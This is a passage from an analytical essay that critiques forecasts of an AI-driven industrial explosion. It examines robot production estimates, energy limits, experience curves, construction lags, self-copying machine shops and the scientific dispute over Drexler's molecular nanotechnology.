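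The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots factories could make in a year, whereas Binder counts all the robots in use. If production rose smoothly from 200,000 to 10 million a year over three years and then doubled in the fourth, factories would have made about 22 million robots by the end of that year, very close to Binder's 20 million. If production had reached only 5 million a year by the start of the fourth year, the total would be about 12 million. At the rates that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, it would be only 4 to 7 million.

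Denain and Rivière's estimate also covers the whole world, while Binder's model covers only the United States. To match Binder's numbers, American buyers would need nearly all the robots the world could make in a favourable case. However, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the build-up, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Both differences would matter in a fully automated economy. Compared with their estimate, Binder's early growth in robot numbers looks possible but somewhat fast.

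### Can output grow tenfold before energy supply doubles?

The energy results are hard to reconcile with the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed human labour within a few years. Even with free labour, energy supply takes 4.1 years to double at today's working hours. It would therefore less than double in three years, so a tenfold rise in output over that time would require each unit of energy to produce more than five times as much as it does now.

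Better-run organisations might supply some of that improvement. But even if they produced three times as much, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, without using more energy, tenfold output would still need 3.3 times today's energy supply. Reaching that level would take a little over five years in the free-labour case, or about three and a half if all equipment worked around the clock. Construction delays would add a year or two to the shorter estimate. Human workers aren't free or unlimited, so an economy that still depended on them would probably expand its power supply more slowly than in the model.

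A threefold saving of energy is unlikely anyway. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, Binder assumes that half of his 12 per cent gain from better management saves only labour, which leaves a saving of about 6 per cent on everything else. Better workers and a larger workforce wouldn't save much energy either. Twice as many people assembling gearboxes need about twice as much steel, and making that steel takes energy. Skilled workers waste less material, but most factories don't waste enough for this to make up the difference.

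Some kinds of output could still rise tenfold. Assembling machinery takes much less energy per dollar than making cement, and American machinery output is small enough to grow many times over before straining the power supply. Firms could also raise the value of physical output, if not the quantity, by improving their products without using more energy. But Davidson and Hadshar apply the tenfold figure to physical production in general, and steel, cement and chemicals can't grow that way.

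The smaller gains from holding the stock of machines fixed fit the energy supply much better. With a 6 per cent energy saving, raising output to 1.7 to 2.7 times today's level would need about 1.6 to 2.5 times today's energy supply. In Binder's free-labour model, the energy supply reaches the upper figure in a little under five years.

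## How growth would speed up during the robot stage

If technology stayed the same, robot factories would keep doubling at the same pace for as long as energy and materials lasted. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to quicken because robots and other machines would become easier to build. Suppose a thousand robots and their factories can build a thousand more robots in a year. If a better design halves the work that goes into each robot, they can build two thousand in that time, which doubles the growth rate and halves the doubling time.

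For growth to speed up, each robot has to take less machine time, material and energy to build. Its price can fall without this happening. If a manufacturer charges less because it has moved to a country with lower wages, its robots are no easier for other robots to build.

### Experience curves from other industries

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. A graph of this relationship is called an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they used figures from other industries. In the table below, the third column is derived from the second.

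| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost with each doubling | What has to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% | Production |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% | Production |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% | Production |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% | Production |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | Production |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research spending |
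| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% | Research spending |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% | Research spending |

From these figures they judge that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. That range leaves out the slower half of the figures for chemicals, energy and agriculture, though a robot economy would need chemicals and energy. The only figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data.

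### Why the Moore's law figure is so low

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's forum post thought the figure for Moore's law must be wrong. Citing an AI's answer, the commenter wrote that transistors get 20 to 30 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, so halving the cost takes about two doublings. On this view, chips have improved so quickly because the number of transistors ever made doubles so often.

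The two figures measure different things, and both could be right. The 0.2 measures research effort and comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which reports that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings. Density doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times over the period, so research effort doubled about 4.2 / 20 = 0.21 times for each doubling of density.

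The hardware row is a better guide for production. It comes from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), whose data include transistors and memory chips. The row's range of 1 to 2.5 fits the commenter's figure.

The whole-economy figure of three, which Davidson and Hadshar use as their middle case, also counts doublings of research effort. They note that applying it to robots assumes that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. They find this roughly reasonable, because twice as many robots provide twice as many chances to gather data and run experiments. But AI would do the research, and the supply of AI researchers depends on data centres. If research effort doubled twice for every doubling of robots, the figure would fall to one and a half. If a shortage of chips made research grow more slowly than the number of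 robots, the figure would be more than three.

### When the formula gives infinite output

Davidson and Hadshar's graph of the three stages has no dates on its time axis, but their figures imply some. Let N be the number of robots as a multiple of the starting number, g the growth rate at the start, and k the number of doublings needed to halve the cost. The growth rate at any later time is then g × N^(1/k), and

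dN/dt = g × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is

N = (1 − gt/k)^(−k)

The bracket shrinks to zero at time t = k/g, so N becomes infinite in a finite time, which never happens with ordinary exponential growth. If the initial doubling time is one year, g is 0.693, so with k = 3, N becomes infinite after 3 / 0.693 = 4.3 years.

The date is later if the growth rate changes only in steps. With k = 3, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which approaches six years. The smooth version fits an experience curve better, since costs fall a little with every unit made.

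| Doublings needed to halve the cost (k) | Years until a thousandfold increase | Years until infinite output, smooth | Years until infinite output, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 20 |
| Costs never fall | 10 | Never | Never |

Infinite output is impossible, so the formula must stop applying before that date. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, make the same point about simple models of the intelligence explosion, in which progress also goes to infinity. They expect real progress to level off at physical limits, and perhaps to slow long before that because of diminishing returns or regulation. In the robot stage, at least one constraint must slow growth before the date of infinite output, whether because energy runs short, costs stop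 falling, or factories take too long to build.

The thousandfold column is more useful, because a thousandfold increase is at least physically conceivable. Falling costs would cut the time needed for that increase from ten years to about four if k is 3, but only to about seven if k is 10.

All these times also assume that people reinvest all output, as Davidson acknowledges in a comment. If they kept reinvesting only about a fifth of it, each time would be five times as long, and the 4.3 years would become nearly 22. Binder's growth rate of 0.32 a year, which allows for consumption, delays and costlier resources, gives 3 / 0.32 = 9.4 years.

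### How fast robots could double when the Earth is full

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit how many robots the Earth can support, and therefore how far this acceleration could go. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If 5 per cent of it powered humanoid robots that each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, it could run 10^14 robots, or roughly 12,000 for every person alive.

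They estimate that manufacturers had built fewer than 10^5 humanoids by 2025. Going from 10^5 to 10^14 is a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. The growth rate would rise by a factor of (10^9)^(1/k), which is about 63 for k = 5, a thousand for k = 3 and a billion for k = 1. Dividing the initial one-year doubling time by these factors gives about six days, nine hours and 0.03 seconds.

The last figure can't be right, because light travels only about 9,000 kilometres in 0.03 seconds, so a signal couldn't cross the Earth in the time it took to build 50 trillion robots. The implied cost is just as absurd, since a robot that costs $100,000 now would cost a hundredth of a cent. With k = 3 it would cost $100, or about $1.40 a kilogram for a 70-kilogram machine, which is close to the price of ordinary unshaped metal. With k = 5 it would cost about $1,600, which is much easier to believe.

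An experience curve describes an industry only over the range of production that has been measured, so it is a mistake to assume that costs will keep falling by the same percentage with each doubling of production forever. Nagy and colleagues' records cover between 10 and 39 years each. Even within that range, forecasts are poor. Using solar prices up to 2009, they projected that solar electricity would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. Thirty further doublings would extend the curve far beyond anything that has happened in most industries.

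The starting number is also too low. Most of the 10^5 humanoids were companion and social robots, such as SoftBank's Pepper, which couldn't work in a factory. By the time robots could build all their own successors, there would probably be many millions of them. Starting with more robots leaves fewer doublings before energy runs short, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that this lowers the maximum speed.

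A larger problem is that the calculation allocates all the energy to robots and none to furnaces, mines or the rest of industry. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy uses today. If energy use grows in step with output, industry as a whole could double fewer than 12 times before reaching that limit.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost (k) | Final doubling time, starting from 10^5 humanoids | Starting from ten million robots | If all industry grows 3,000-fold |
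|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 15 days | 74 days |
| 3 | 9 hours | 1.7 days | 25 days |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 hours |

Davidson and Hadshar use their version to argue that doubling times of days or weeks are possible before the Earth is full. If all of industry is counted, the doubling time is still about three and a half weeks in their middle case, but two and a half months in their slow case. More efficient machines would leave room for more doublings.

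### Whether making more causes costs to fall

The method assumes that costs fall because factories make more. They might also fall over time because science advances elsewhere. Nagy and colleagues tested formulas for several such explanations on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted each formula to a technology's early cost data and checked how well it predicted later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year regardless of output, did almost as well.

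Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two are hard to separate. If production grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially, cost will follow Wright's law even if neither trend causes the other. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that Sahal's formula closely matched the experience curves they measured.

This matters little for ordinary forecasts, because output usually keeps growing at about its old pace. In an industrial explosion, output would grow far faster, and the two laws would give very different predictions. Suppose an industry's output has been doubling every three years while its costs have halved every nine. Under Wright's law, costs halve with every three doublings of output, so if output began doubling every year, growth would accelerate until output became infinite after 4.3 years. If costs fell with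 time alone, the growth rate would be only about 40 per cent higher by then.

The truth is probably between the two. Factories do improve with production experience, and AI could speed up research that would otherwise take decades. Some of the gain may also come from economies of scale. Nagy and colleagues found that a formula based only on each year's output did worse over short periods but not much worse overall. Larger factories would help a robot economy too, but only until each factory reached its most efficient size.

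### One curve for every kind of machine

Davidson and Hadshar apply a single experience curve to everything, although they warn that one kind of equipment with a worse curve could hold back growth if there were no substitute for it. For example, suppose half the cost of copying the industrial base is in robots and electronics, whose cost halves with every doubling, and half is in buildings, metals and chemicals, whose cost takes ten doublings to halve. After ten doublings, the first half costs almost nothing, but the second has fallen only from 50 to 25 per cent of the original total. The growth rate has therefore risen about fourfold, whereas it would have risen about a thousandfold if the faster curve applied to everything.

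Robots probably make up a much smaller share of the cost than in this example, since even free labour would raise Binder's growth rate only slightly. A steep experience curve for humanoids would therefore make little difference by itself. Steelworks, power stations and machine tools would also have to become cheaper, and people have been making those for so long that doubling cumulative production takes far more new output than it does for robots.

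Past progress in manufacturing may also not have been the kind that would speed up a robot economy. Since 1947, American firms have cut costs mostly by replacing workers with more machinery. That counts as progress on an experience curve measured in dollars, but it would slow a robot economy down.

AI engineers would try to reduce the equipment, energy and construction time needed to make more equipment, a goal few firms have had reason to pursue for its own sake. They might make quick gains at first, but the borrowed curves are weak evidence for how large those gains would be, since they mostly come from the work of engineers with other goals.

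### Would superintelligence learn faster?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's post that experience curves should be steeper for superintelligent AI. He reasoned that it would learn faster than humans and need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice, so it would take fewer doublings of production to halve the cost.

Davidson suggested that this would give a one-time gain instead. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot built, reaching a given doubling time would take 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and costs would then fall along the same curve. With k = 3, counting every newly built robot as ten would shorten the time to infinite output from 4.3 years to about 2.3.

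Kokotajlo replied with the example of a rope bridge. Modern engineers can calculate the loads and build a working bridge at the first attempt, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. When understanding replaces trial and error like this, the advantage can be far more than tenfold. He also pointed out that until people mechanised logging, the price of firewood probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, even though production rose enormously.

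Davidson largely accepted this. He thought superintelligence might find new ways of organising research, much as humans found the scientific method, and learn perhaps 10,000 times as much from each unit. The result could be one enormous gain or a curve that stays steeper.

It would be hard to tell from the early years which of them was right. A curve twice as steep, with k = 1.5, gives infinite output after 2.2 years, almost the same time as with Davidson's one-time gain. The results differ much later, after a billionfold increase. By then, a tenfold gain in learning would cut the final doubling time from nine hours to about four, while the steeper curve would cut it to half a minute.

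The firewood example also counts against relying on experience curves at all. Firewood production rose for millennia, but costs stayed the same because nobody had a better method. Growth could speed up before many robots exist if superintelligence can find better methods by reasoning, but if it can't, building more robots may not speed it up much.

### How construction time holds growth back

Cheaper machines speed up growth less when they take a long time to build. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post gave mines as an example, which typically take more than a decade to find and assess, 1.8 years to plan and permit, and 2.6 years to build. Davidson replied that even a three-year wait for a new mine needn't prevent annual doublings, because builders could increase the number of mines eightfold every three years. Mines are a small enough part of industry to make this affordable.

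That works if the economy doubles once a year. If it doubled every three months, it would double 12 times in three years, and builders would have to start work on about 4,000 mines for every one in use.

The same problem affects the whole economy. Let A be the growth rate if new capital were ready immediately, and L the lag, in years, between making the materials for a new machine and putting it to work. Capital that comes into use today depends on what the economy could produce L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The actual growth rate therefore satisfies

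g = A × e^(−gL)

Halving the cost of machines doubles A. The next table shows what that does to growth if the lag stays at six months.

| A (growth rate with no lag) | Doubling time with no lag | Growth rate with a six-month lag | Doubling time with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.4 months | 0.59 | 14.0 months |
| 1.6 | 5.2 months | 0.98 | 8.5 months |
| 3.2 | 2.6 months | 1.51 | 5.5 months |
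| 6.4 | 1.3 months | 2.17 | 3.8 months |
| 12.8 | 20 days | 2.9 | 2.8 months |
| 25.6 | 10 days | 3.8 | 2.2 months |

The first halving of costs raises the growth rate by about two-thirds, from 0.59 to 0.98, but the last halving in the table raises it by less than a third, from 2.9 to 3.8. Without a lag, each halving would have doubled the growth rate.

A fixed lag also prevents output from becoming infinite, because everything that comes into use in the next six months depends on machines that already exist. Growth still accelerates, but more slowly. If costs halve after every three doublings and the rate changes in steps, 12 doublings take 4.9 years without a lag and 8 years with one. Those 12 doublings would slightly exceed the 3,000-fold growth that energy use has room for. By then the economy would be doubling every 2.8 months with the lag, compared with every 20 days without it.

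Assuming a six-month lag for everything is pessimistic, since Binder applies that lag only to buildings and allows one month for equipment. With a one-month lag throughout, the doubling time at A = 12.8 would be about 36 days. If construction time halved whenever costs did, the lag would not weaken the acceleration. For example, doubling A from 0.8 to 1.6 and halving the lag from six months to three would raise the growth rate from 0.59 to 1.19.

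Experience curves don't show whether that would happen, because they track how much a product costs, not how long it takes to make. Some of the time is easy to save, such as nights when nobody works and months spent waiting for permits. Robots could also assemble large sections elsewhere and bring them to the site. But concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure, and cheaper robots don't speed up either process.

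## How nanotechnology would take over manufacturing

Davidson and Hadshar expect machines of ordinary size to eventually reach a limit on how fast they can build things. Smaller machines could build faster, so manufacturers would keep shrinking their equipment until it handled single molecules. The argument is six sentences long and gives two reasons for thinking that small things are quicker to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms, and a small object has more surface for its weight through which to take in material. For the engineering, their footnotes cite two books by Eric Drexler, *Nanosystems* (1992) and *Radical Abundance* (2013). They don't discuss whether Drexler's machines would work, which scientists have debated for decades.

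### Why smaller machines work faster

Imagine a robot arm one metre long that picks up a part, fits it and returns for the next. A copy one-tenth as long moves its hand at the same speed but has only a tenth as far to go, so it finishes in a tenth of the time. In general, moving a distance L at speed v takes a time

t = L / v

The small arm weighs a thousandth as much as the large one, and the parts it handles are lighter by the same factor. Each arm therefore moves the same fraction of its own weight per cycle, but the small arm completes ten times as many cycles in the same time.

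| | One large arm | One arm a tenth as long | A thousand of the small arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| Time per cycle | 1 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Material handled per hour | 1 | 1/100 | 10 |
| Power used | 1 | 1/100 | 10 |

Keeping the speed the same is reasonable because it puts no extra strain on the machine. To reach full speed over a tenth of the distance, the small arm has to accelerate ten times as hard. But it has a thousandth of the mass, so the force is only a hundredth as large. Its cross-section is also a hundredth as large, so each square millimetre carries the same load as in the large arm. However, the faster work uses ten times as much power and produces ten times as much heat per kilogram of machinery.

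Drexler takes the rule much further. In a 2003 debate quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), he said that shrinking moving parts by a factor of a million would make them work a million times as often and raise a factory's output per kilogram by the same factor.

Some processes don't speed up like this. A chemical reaction that takes an hour in a large tank usually takes about an hour in a small one. A small piece of steel heats through quickly, but it also cools quickly, so a small oven wastes more energy per kilogram heated. Ordinary electric motors lose force faster than the rest of the machine as they shrink, so a small machine needs a motor that is large for its size. Drexler's designs include motors that use electric charge instead of magnets.

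Manufacturers could switch to smaller machines before large ones reached their limit. A firm would buy smaller machines as soon as they repaid their cost sooner than large ones, just as it would buy a robot as soon as the robot was cheaper than a worker. Without smaller machines, growth would stop accelerating because of the limit on large ones, but the date of the switch depends on when someone can build small machines that work.

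Freitas and Merkle compare how long proposed self-copying machines of various sizes would take to copy themselves. A 100-tonne lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s would take a year. A 20-kilogram machine proposed by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt would take about four and a half months. Freitas and Merkle conclude that machines a metre or more across would need months or years unless they used nanoscale manufacturing. But nobody has built these machines, and the estimates vary for reasons other than size. Another design is about four times as heavy as NASA's and would take 54 times as long.

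### A machine shop one-fifth the size

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) estimated what modestly smaller machines could achieve. His proposed Autofac is a metal shed that is one metre on each side and weighs 50 kilograms. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall would operate a lathe, a milling machine, a grinder, an oven and other tools, all about a fifth of the normal size. An AI in a data centre would direct the work. After someone loaded 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, the Autofac would build another Autofac in about five weeks.

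Feynman starts from a full-sized shop, which would weigh 6,250 kilograms, and estimates that one machinist would take about a year to build another shop like it. He gets this figure by subtracting the cost of the steel from the price of the machines and assuming the rest is labour. A professional machinist he asked gave a similar estimate, which Feynman calls weak evidence. He then makes three adjustments.

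| Assumption | Effect on time | Time to make a copy |
|---|---|---|
| One machinist in a full-sized shop | | 1 year |
| A robot works without rest | Divided by 4 | 3 months |
| The robot is clumsier than a person | Multiplied by 2 | 6 months |
| Everything is a fifth of the size | Divided by 5 | 5 weeks |

The smaller size therefore accounts for a factor of five. The robot's longer hours and clumsiness together account for the remaining factor of two, which a full-sized shop would also gain.

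The result depends heavily on the first line. If a machinist needed five years instead of one, the Autofac would take six months. The result also depends on how much of the work gets faster in a smaller shop, since clearing a jam or deciding how to clamp an awkward part may take just as long. If half the machinist's time went on work like that, the Autofac would take about 16 weeks.

Feynman acknowledges that the oven and motors don't scale well, but he thinks they are too small a part of the shop to matter much. Steelmaking is a bigger exception, because a small pool of molten steel cools too fast. He guesses that a mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time. A mill that size could supply 15,000 Autofacs, so they would have to share one.

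#### What the machine shop can't make

Feynman estimates that an Autofac's supplies would be 92 per cent steel by weight, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including all the electronics. He imagines starting with one Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. If the number of Autofacs doubled every five weeks, there would be a thousand after a year and a billion after three.

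The other 2 per cent would become a problem long before that. The last doubling alone would require more than 500 million sets of electronics and other imported parts in about five weeks, roughly four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones. One commenter argued that the imported share should be measured by its value, or by how many people it takes to make, instead of by weight. Carl Feynman agreed that these parts are worth far more per kilogram than steel. The Autofacs could therefore double every five weeks only while outside factories kept up with demand. After that, they could multiply no faster than the electronics industry grew.

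Other commenters questioned whether such a simple shop could maintain itself. Modern shops cut steel with carbide tools, which the Autofac couldn't make. Feynman replied that it could use hardened steel tools, as machinists once did, and sharpen and reharden them when they wore down. A critic answered that this kind of steel needs uncommon metals and that firms switched to carbide because it was more efficient. Feynman had a better answer to the worry that each copy would be less precise than the last. Between about 1750 and 1840, toolmakers developed ways to make precise tools with less precise ones, and an Autofac could use these methods in every generation.

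The most relevant practical evidence came from someone whose former employer had spent more than ten years trying to fully automate its machining. The machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to handle the rest, which Feynman's plan relies on AI to do.

An Autofac also makes only small parts. To produce full-sized goods, it would have to build a slightly larger Autofac, which would build a larger one still. Since larger machines take longer to copy themselves, Feynman recommends multiplying at the smallest size and scaling up only at the end. Ten doublings would take about a year for the small shops and five years for full-sized ones. Even if scaling up took as long as copying a full-sized shop, it would add only six months.

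#### Could the shops keep shrinking?

The physicist Richard Feynman proposed in 1959 that machine shops could build smaller machine shops, which would build even smaller ones. Freitas and Merkle treat this as the original top-down route to nanotechnology. Ten fivefold reductions would shrink a one-metre machine to a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, the length of the robot arm in Drexler's design.

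Metalworking would stop being useful well before the tenth step. Steel is made of crystal grains, typically about a hundredth of a millimetre across, and a cutting tool can't shape a gear smaller than a grain as it would a larger piece of steel. Engineers would have to build a gear that small from molecules, which is a problem in chemistry. Success with a fivefold reduction would therefore be poor evidence that the last few steps are possible.

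### How Drexler's factory would work

People have used the word "nanotechnology" for different things. Whole Earth Review's *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) found that the director of an American laboratory used it for making small devices with chip-making techniques, while a chemist used it for synthetic organic chemistry. Drexler meant microscopic robots that could copy themselves and assemble matter atom by atom. Most of today's nanotechnology products are much simpler, such as the fine particles in some sunscreens. Their makers control the average particle size but don't choose where each atom goes.

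In atomically precise manufacturing, machines would control where each molecule reacts. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid, where they collide at random, and choose conditions that favour the reaction they want. In a process called mechanosynthesis, Drexler's machines would hold a reactive molecule on the tip of a tool and press it against a particular spot on the workpiece. The molecule would bond there and stay behind when the tool moved away.

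Freitas and Merkle summarise the factory that Drexler designed in *Nanosystems*. Small organic molecules arrive in a liquid, and a sorting mechanism selects them and turns them the right way round. Devices like tiny conveyor belts, which Drexler calls mills, then carry reactive tools past the workpieces, adding a few atoms at each step. The mills make standard blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms join these into larger blocks, and larger, slower arms join those, until the last of ten stages produces an object about 20 centimetres across.

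A single arm would be useless for making anything large. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a machine that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of product. A factory would need an enormous number of machines, but they could be tiny. To make a kilogram of carbon parts in an hour at a million atoms a second each, it would need about 14 million billion arms. If each were a solid carbon cylinder with the dimensions of Drexler's arm, 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, they would weigh about 3.5 grams altogether. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)

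An arm that size would contain about 12 million atoms, so at a million atoms per second it could place as many atoms as it contains in 12 seconds. If its tip travelled 100 nanometres and back a million times a second, its average speed would be 0.2 metres per second, slower than a person usually walks.

Drexler calculated that a factory weighing about a kilogram could make about a kilogram of products an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour. That condition matters as much here as it does for the Autofac, and Drexler's work didn't provide a complete blueprint. The introduction to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes earlier theoretical work as incomplete and fragmentary, even though the paper was meant to advance the same programme.

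The larger stages would take up much of the hour. In a simpler arrangement by Ralph Merkle, four half-sized modules supply each full-sized one. The smaller modules work twice as fast, so they make eight parts in the time the larger module takes to combine them. Freitas and Merkle show that adding another stage of twice the size makes the factory eight times as heavy but only quadruples its output, so the factory takes twice as long to produce its own weight. As with Autofacs, the quickest way to grow would be for small machines to build more small machines, leaving large products until the end.

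#### What it could make

Davidson and Hadshar describe the third stage in one place as building "arbitrary structures within physical limits" and in another as building "a very wide range of structures". Drexler's position supports only the second description. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, he said that the technology does not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object. He envisioned factories the size of a desktop or larger, using common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

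That range might still be wide enough for an industrial explosion, because strong carbon structures could replace many metal ones. But the factory would have to make its own motors, computers and sorting devices from materials it could handle. If it needed any part it couldn't make, it would depend on outside suppliers, as the Autofac does.

### The dispute over whether it is possible

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. He argued in 2001 that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms as well as the one being added, so a machine would need a separate finger to control each of them. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they would also be made of atoms, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

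In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler replied that such fingers "solve no problems and thus appear in no proposals". His tools would hold one reactive molecule and rely on ordinary chemical forces to arrange the atoms around it. Smalley then argued that controlling reactions this way would require something like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up reactions in cells. Enzymes generally need water, and many of the materials Drexler wanted can't be made in it. Drexler answered that his machines would do chemistry without water or enzymes.

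Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since a tool can guide a reaction without gripping every atom. But that doesn't show that the reactions he proposed would work, or that there are enough of them to build a whole factory. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* reports that most mainstream scientists paid little attention to the more radical claims and that nobody knew whether Smalley was right.

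#### Thermal motion

The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), raised objections about engineering more than individual chemical reactions. At room temperature, all molecules jiggle. Biological machines are soft and use this motion, whereas Drexler's would have to be stiff enough to resist it.

A standard formula gives the typical distance, σ, by which heat moves the tip of an arm in any one direction:

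σ = √(E / s)

E is the thermal energy, about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and s is the arm's stiffness. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm would usually be close enough to the right atom. The chance that its tip is at least a distance d off to the side is

p = e^(−d² / 2σ²)

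For d = 0.15 nanometres, that is about one in a trillion. If the arm were a tenth as stiff, the chance would be about one in 15. Thermal motion could therefore be a minor nuisance or ruin the product, depending on how stiff engineers can make the machinery. Drexler's design uses a short, thick arm for this reason, and Freitas and Merkle report that he calculated an error rate of possibly one in a million billion.

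This is a strong reply to the claim that thermal motion makes precise placement impossible, but it covers only one source of error. Even a correctly positioned tool could fail to release its molecule or react with the wrong neighbour.

Rare errors also add up. A kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so an error rate of one in a trillion would put 50 trillion of them in the wrong place. Most would do no harm in a solid block, but a misplaced atom could jam a tiny bearing. Freitas and Merkle discuss a small assembler that would be thrown away after a single error. They note that this wouldn't work for larger machines, because radiation would almost certainly damage at least one atom. A factory would need spare parts and ways to isolate faults, which would make it more complicated and harder to copy.

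#### Surfaces and stray molecules

Very small parts also have a large share of their atoms on the surface. In a cubic block with ten atoms along each edge, about 49 per cent of the atoms are on the surface, compared with only 0.6 per cent in a block with a thousand atoms along each edge. Surface atoms have fewer neighbours to bond with, so they may shift into a new arrangement or stick to whatever they touch. Jones argued that a tiny gear might therefore not keep its designed shape.

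Drexler proposed building with stiff, diamond-like materials and capping their exposed atoms with others, such as hydrogen, to leave no free bonds. *Nanosystems* covers both surface stability and positional errors. His answer is plausible for simple diamond surfaces, which chemists understand well. But a factory would need many different curved and moving parts, and each would have to keep its shape while rubbing against others.

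Jones also questioned how raw materials would get in. Reactive tools would bond with any stray molecule they met, so the inside of the factory would have to be almost perfectly clean. Drexler's raw materials would arrive in a liquid full of other molecules, and his sorting mechanism would have to let in the right molecules and keep out water, oxygen and everything else, continuously and at great speed.

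*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review, warns that obstacles like these could prove insurmountable in practice. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* (2025) disagrees, partly because there are so many possible designs. Its author claims little knowledge of physics, but the point has some force, since ruling out one kind of gear wouldn't rule out every small machine. However, it doesn't show how fast a workable design would be, and the three-stage model needs a fast one.

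### What laboratories have built

Researchers can already move single atoms. In 1989, scientists at IBM used the tip of a scanning microscope to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. They slid the atoms across a very cold metal surface, which is easier than forming the strong chemical bonds that a machine part would need.

An experiment in 2003 came closer to mechanosynthesis. Researchers used a microscope tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others in the gaps, working in a vacuum at 78 kelvin (about −195°C). The surface illustrates Jones's point, because its outer atoms rearrange into a pattern quite different from the one inside the crystal. The technique was still difficult two decades later. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, a review of Drexler's book, Rintamaki (2024) set himself the goal of repeating the experiment within three months and called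 this "very, very, very, very ambitious".

Replacing atoms one at a time is far from making a machine. At one atom a minute, an arm of 12 million atoms would take about 23 years to build. The microscope is much larger than anything it builds and can't make any of its own parts. Freitas and Merkle helped start the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to develop mechanosynthesis with diamond-like materials, but the collaboration has not produced a working assembler.

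DNA offers another way to make precise structures. Since Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami in 2006, researchers have folded long strands into chosen shapes by adding short strands that hold them in place. *A self-assembled nanoscale robotic arm controlled by electric fields* (Kopperger et al., 2018) describes a DNA arm 25 nanometres long that could change position within milliseconds. Drexler's arm would complete a cycle about a thousand times faster, and its hand would carry out chemical reactions.

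Some DNA structures can make copies of themselves. In *Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts*, Xiaojin He and colleagues (2017) used pairs of small rafts as templates on which matching pairs could form, and the number of pairs grew exponentially. But the process only joined finished rafts that the researchers supplied, and they had to change the temperature and shine ultraviolet light on the rafts in each cycle.

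Scientists can also design new proteins by computer, work for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. In *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (2022), Courbet and colleagues reported proteins that assembled themselves into a ring around an axle. The ring and axle could turn relative to each other, but no fuel drove them in a chosen direction. Bacteria or other cells usually make such proteins, so the machinery that copies them is still biological.

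Of these approaches, atom-by-atom assembly gives the most direct control but is extremely slow. DNA and proteins can form vast numbers of identical structures at once, but these structures are soft and usually need water. Drexler's proposed route starts with such molecules and uses them to build successively stiffer machines. None of the experiments described here includes a machine that makes the parts for its successor.

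### Using biology instead

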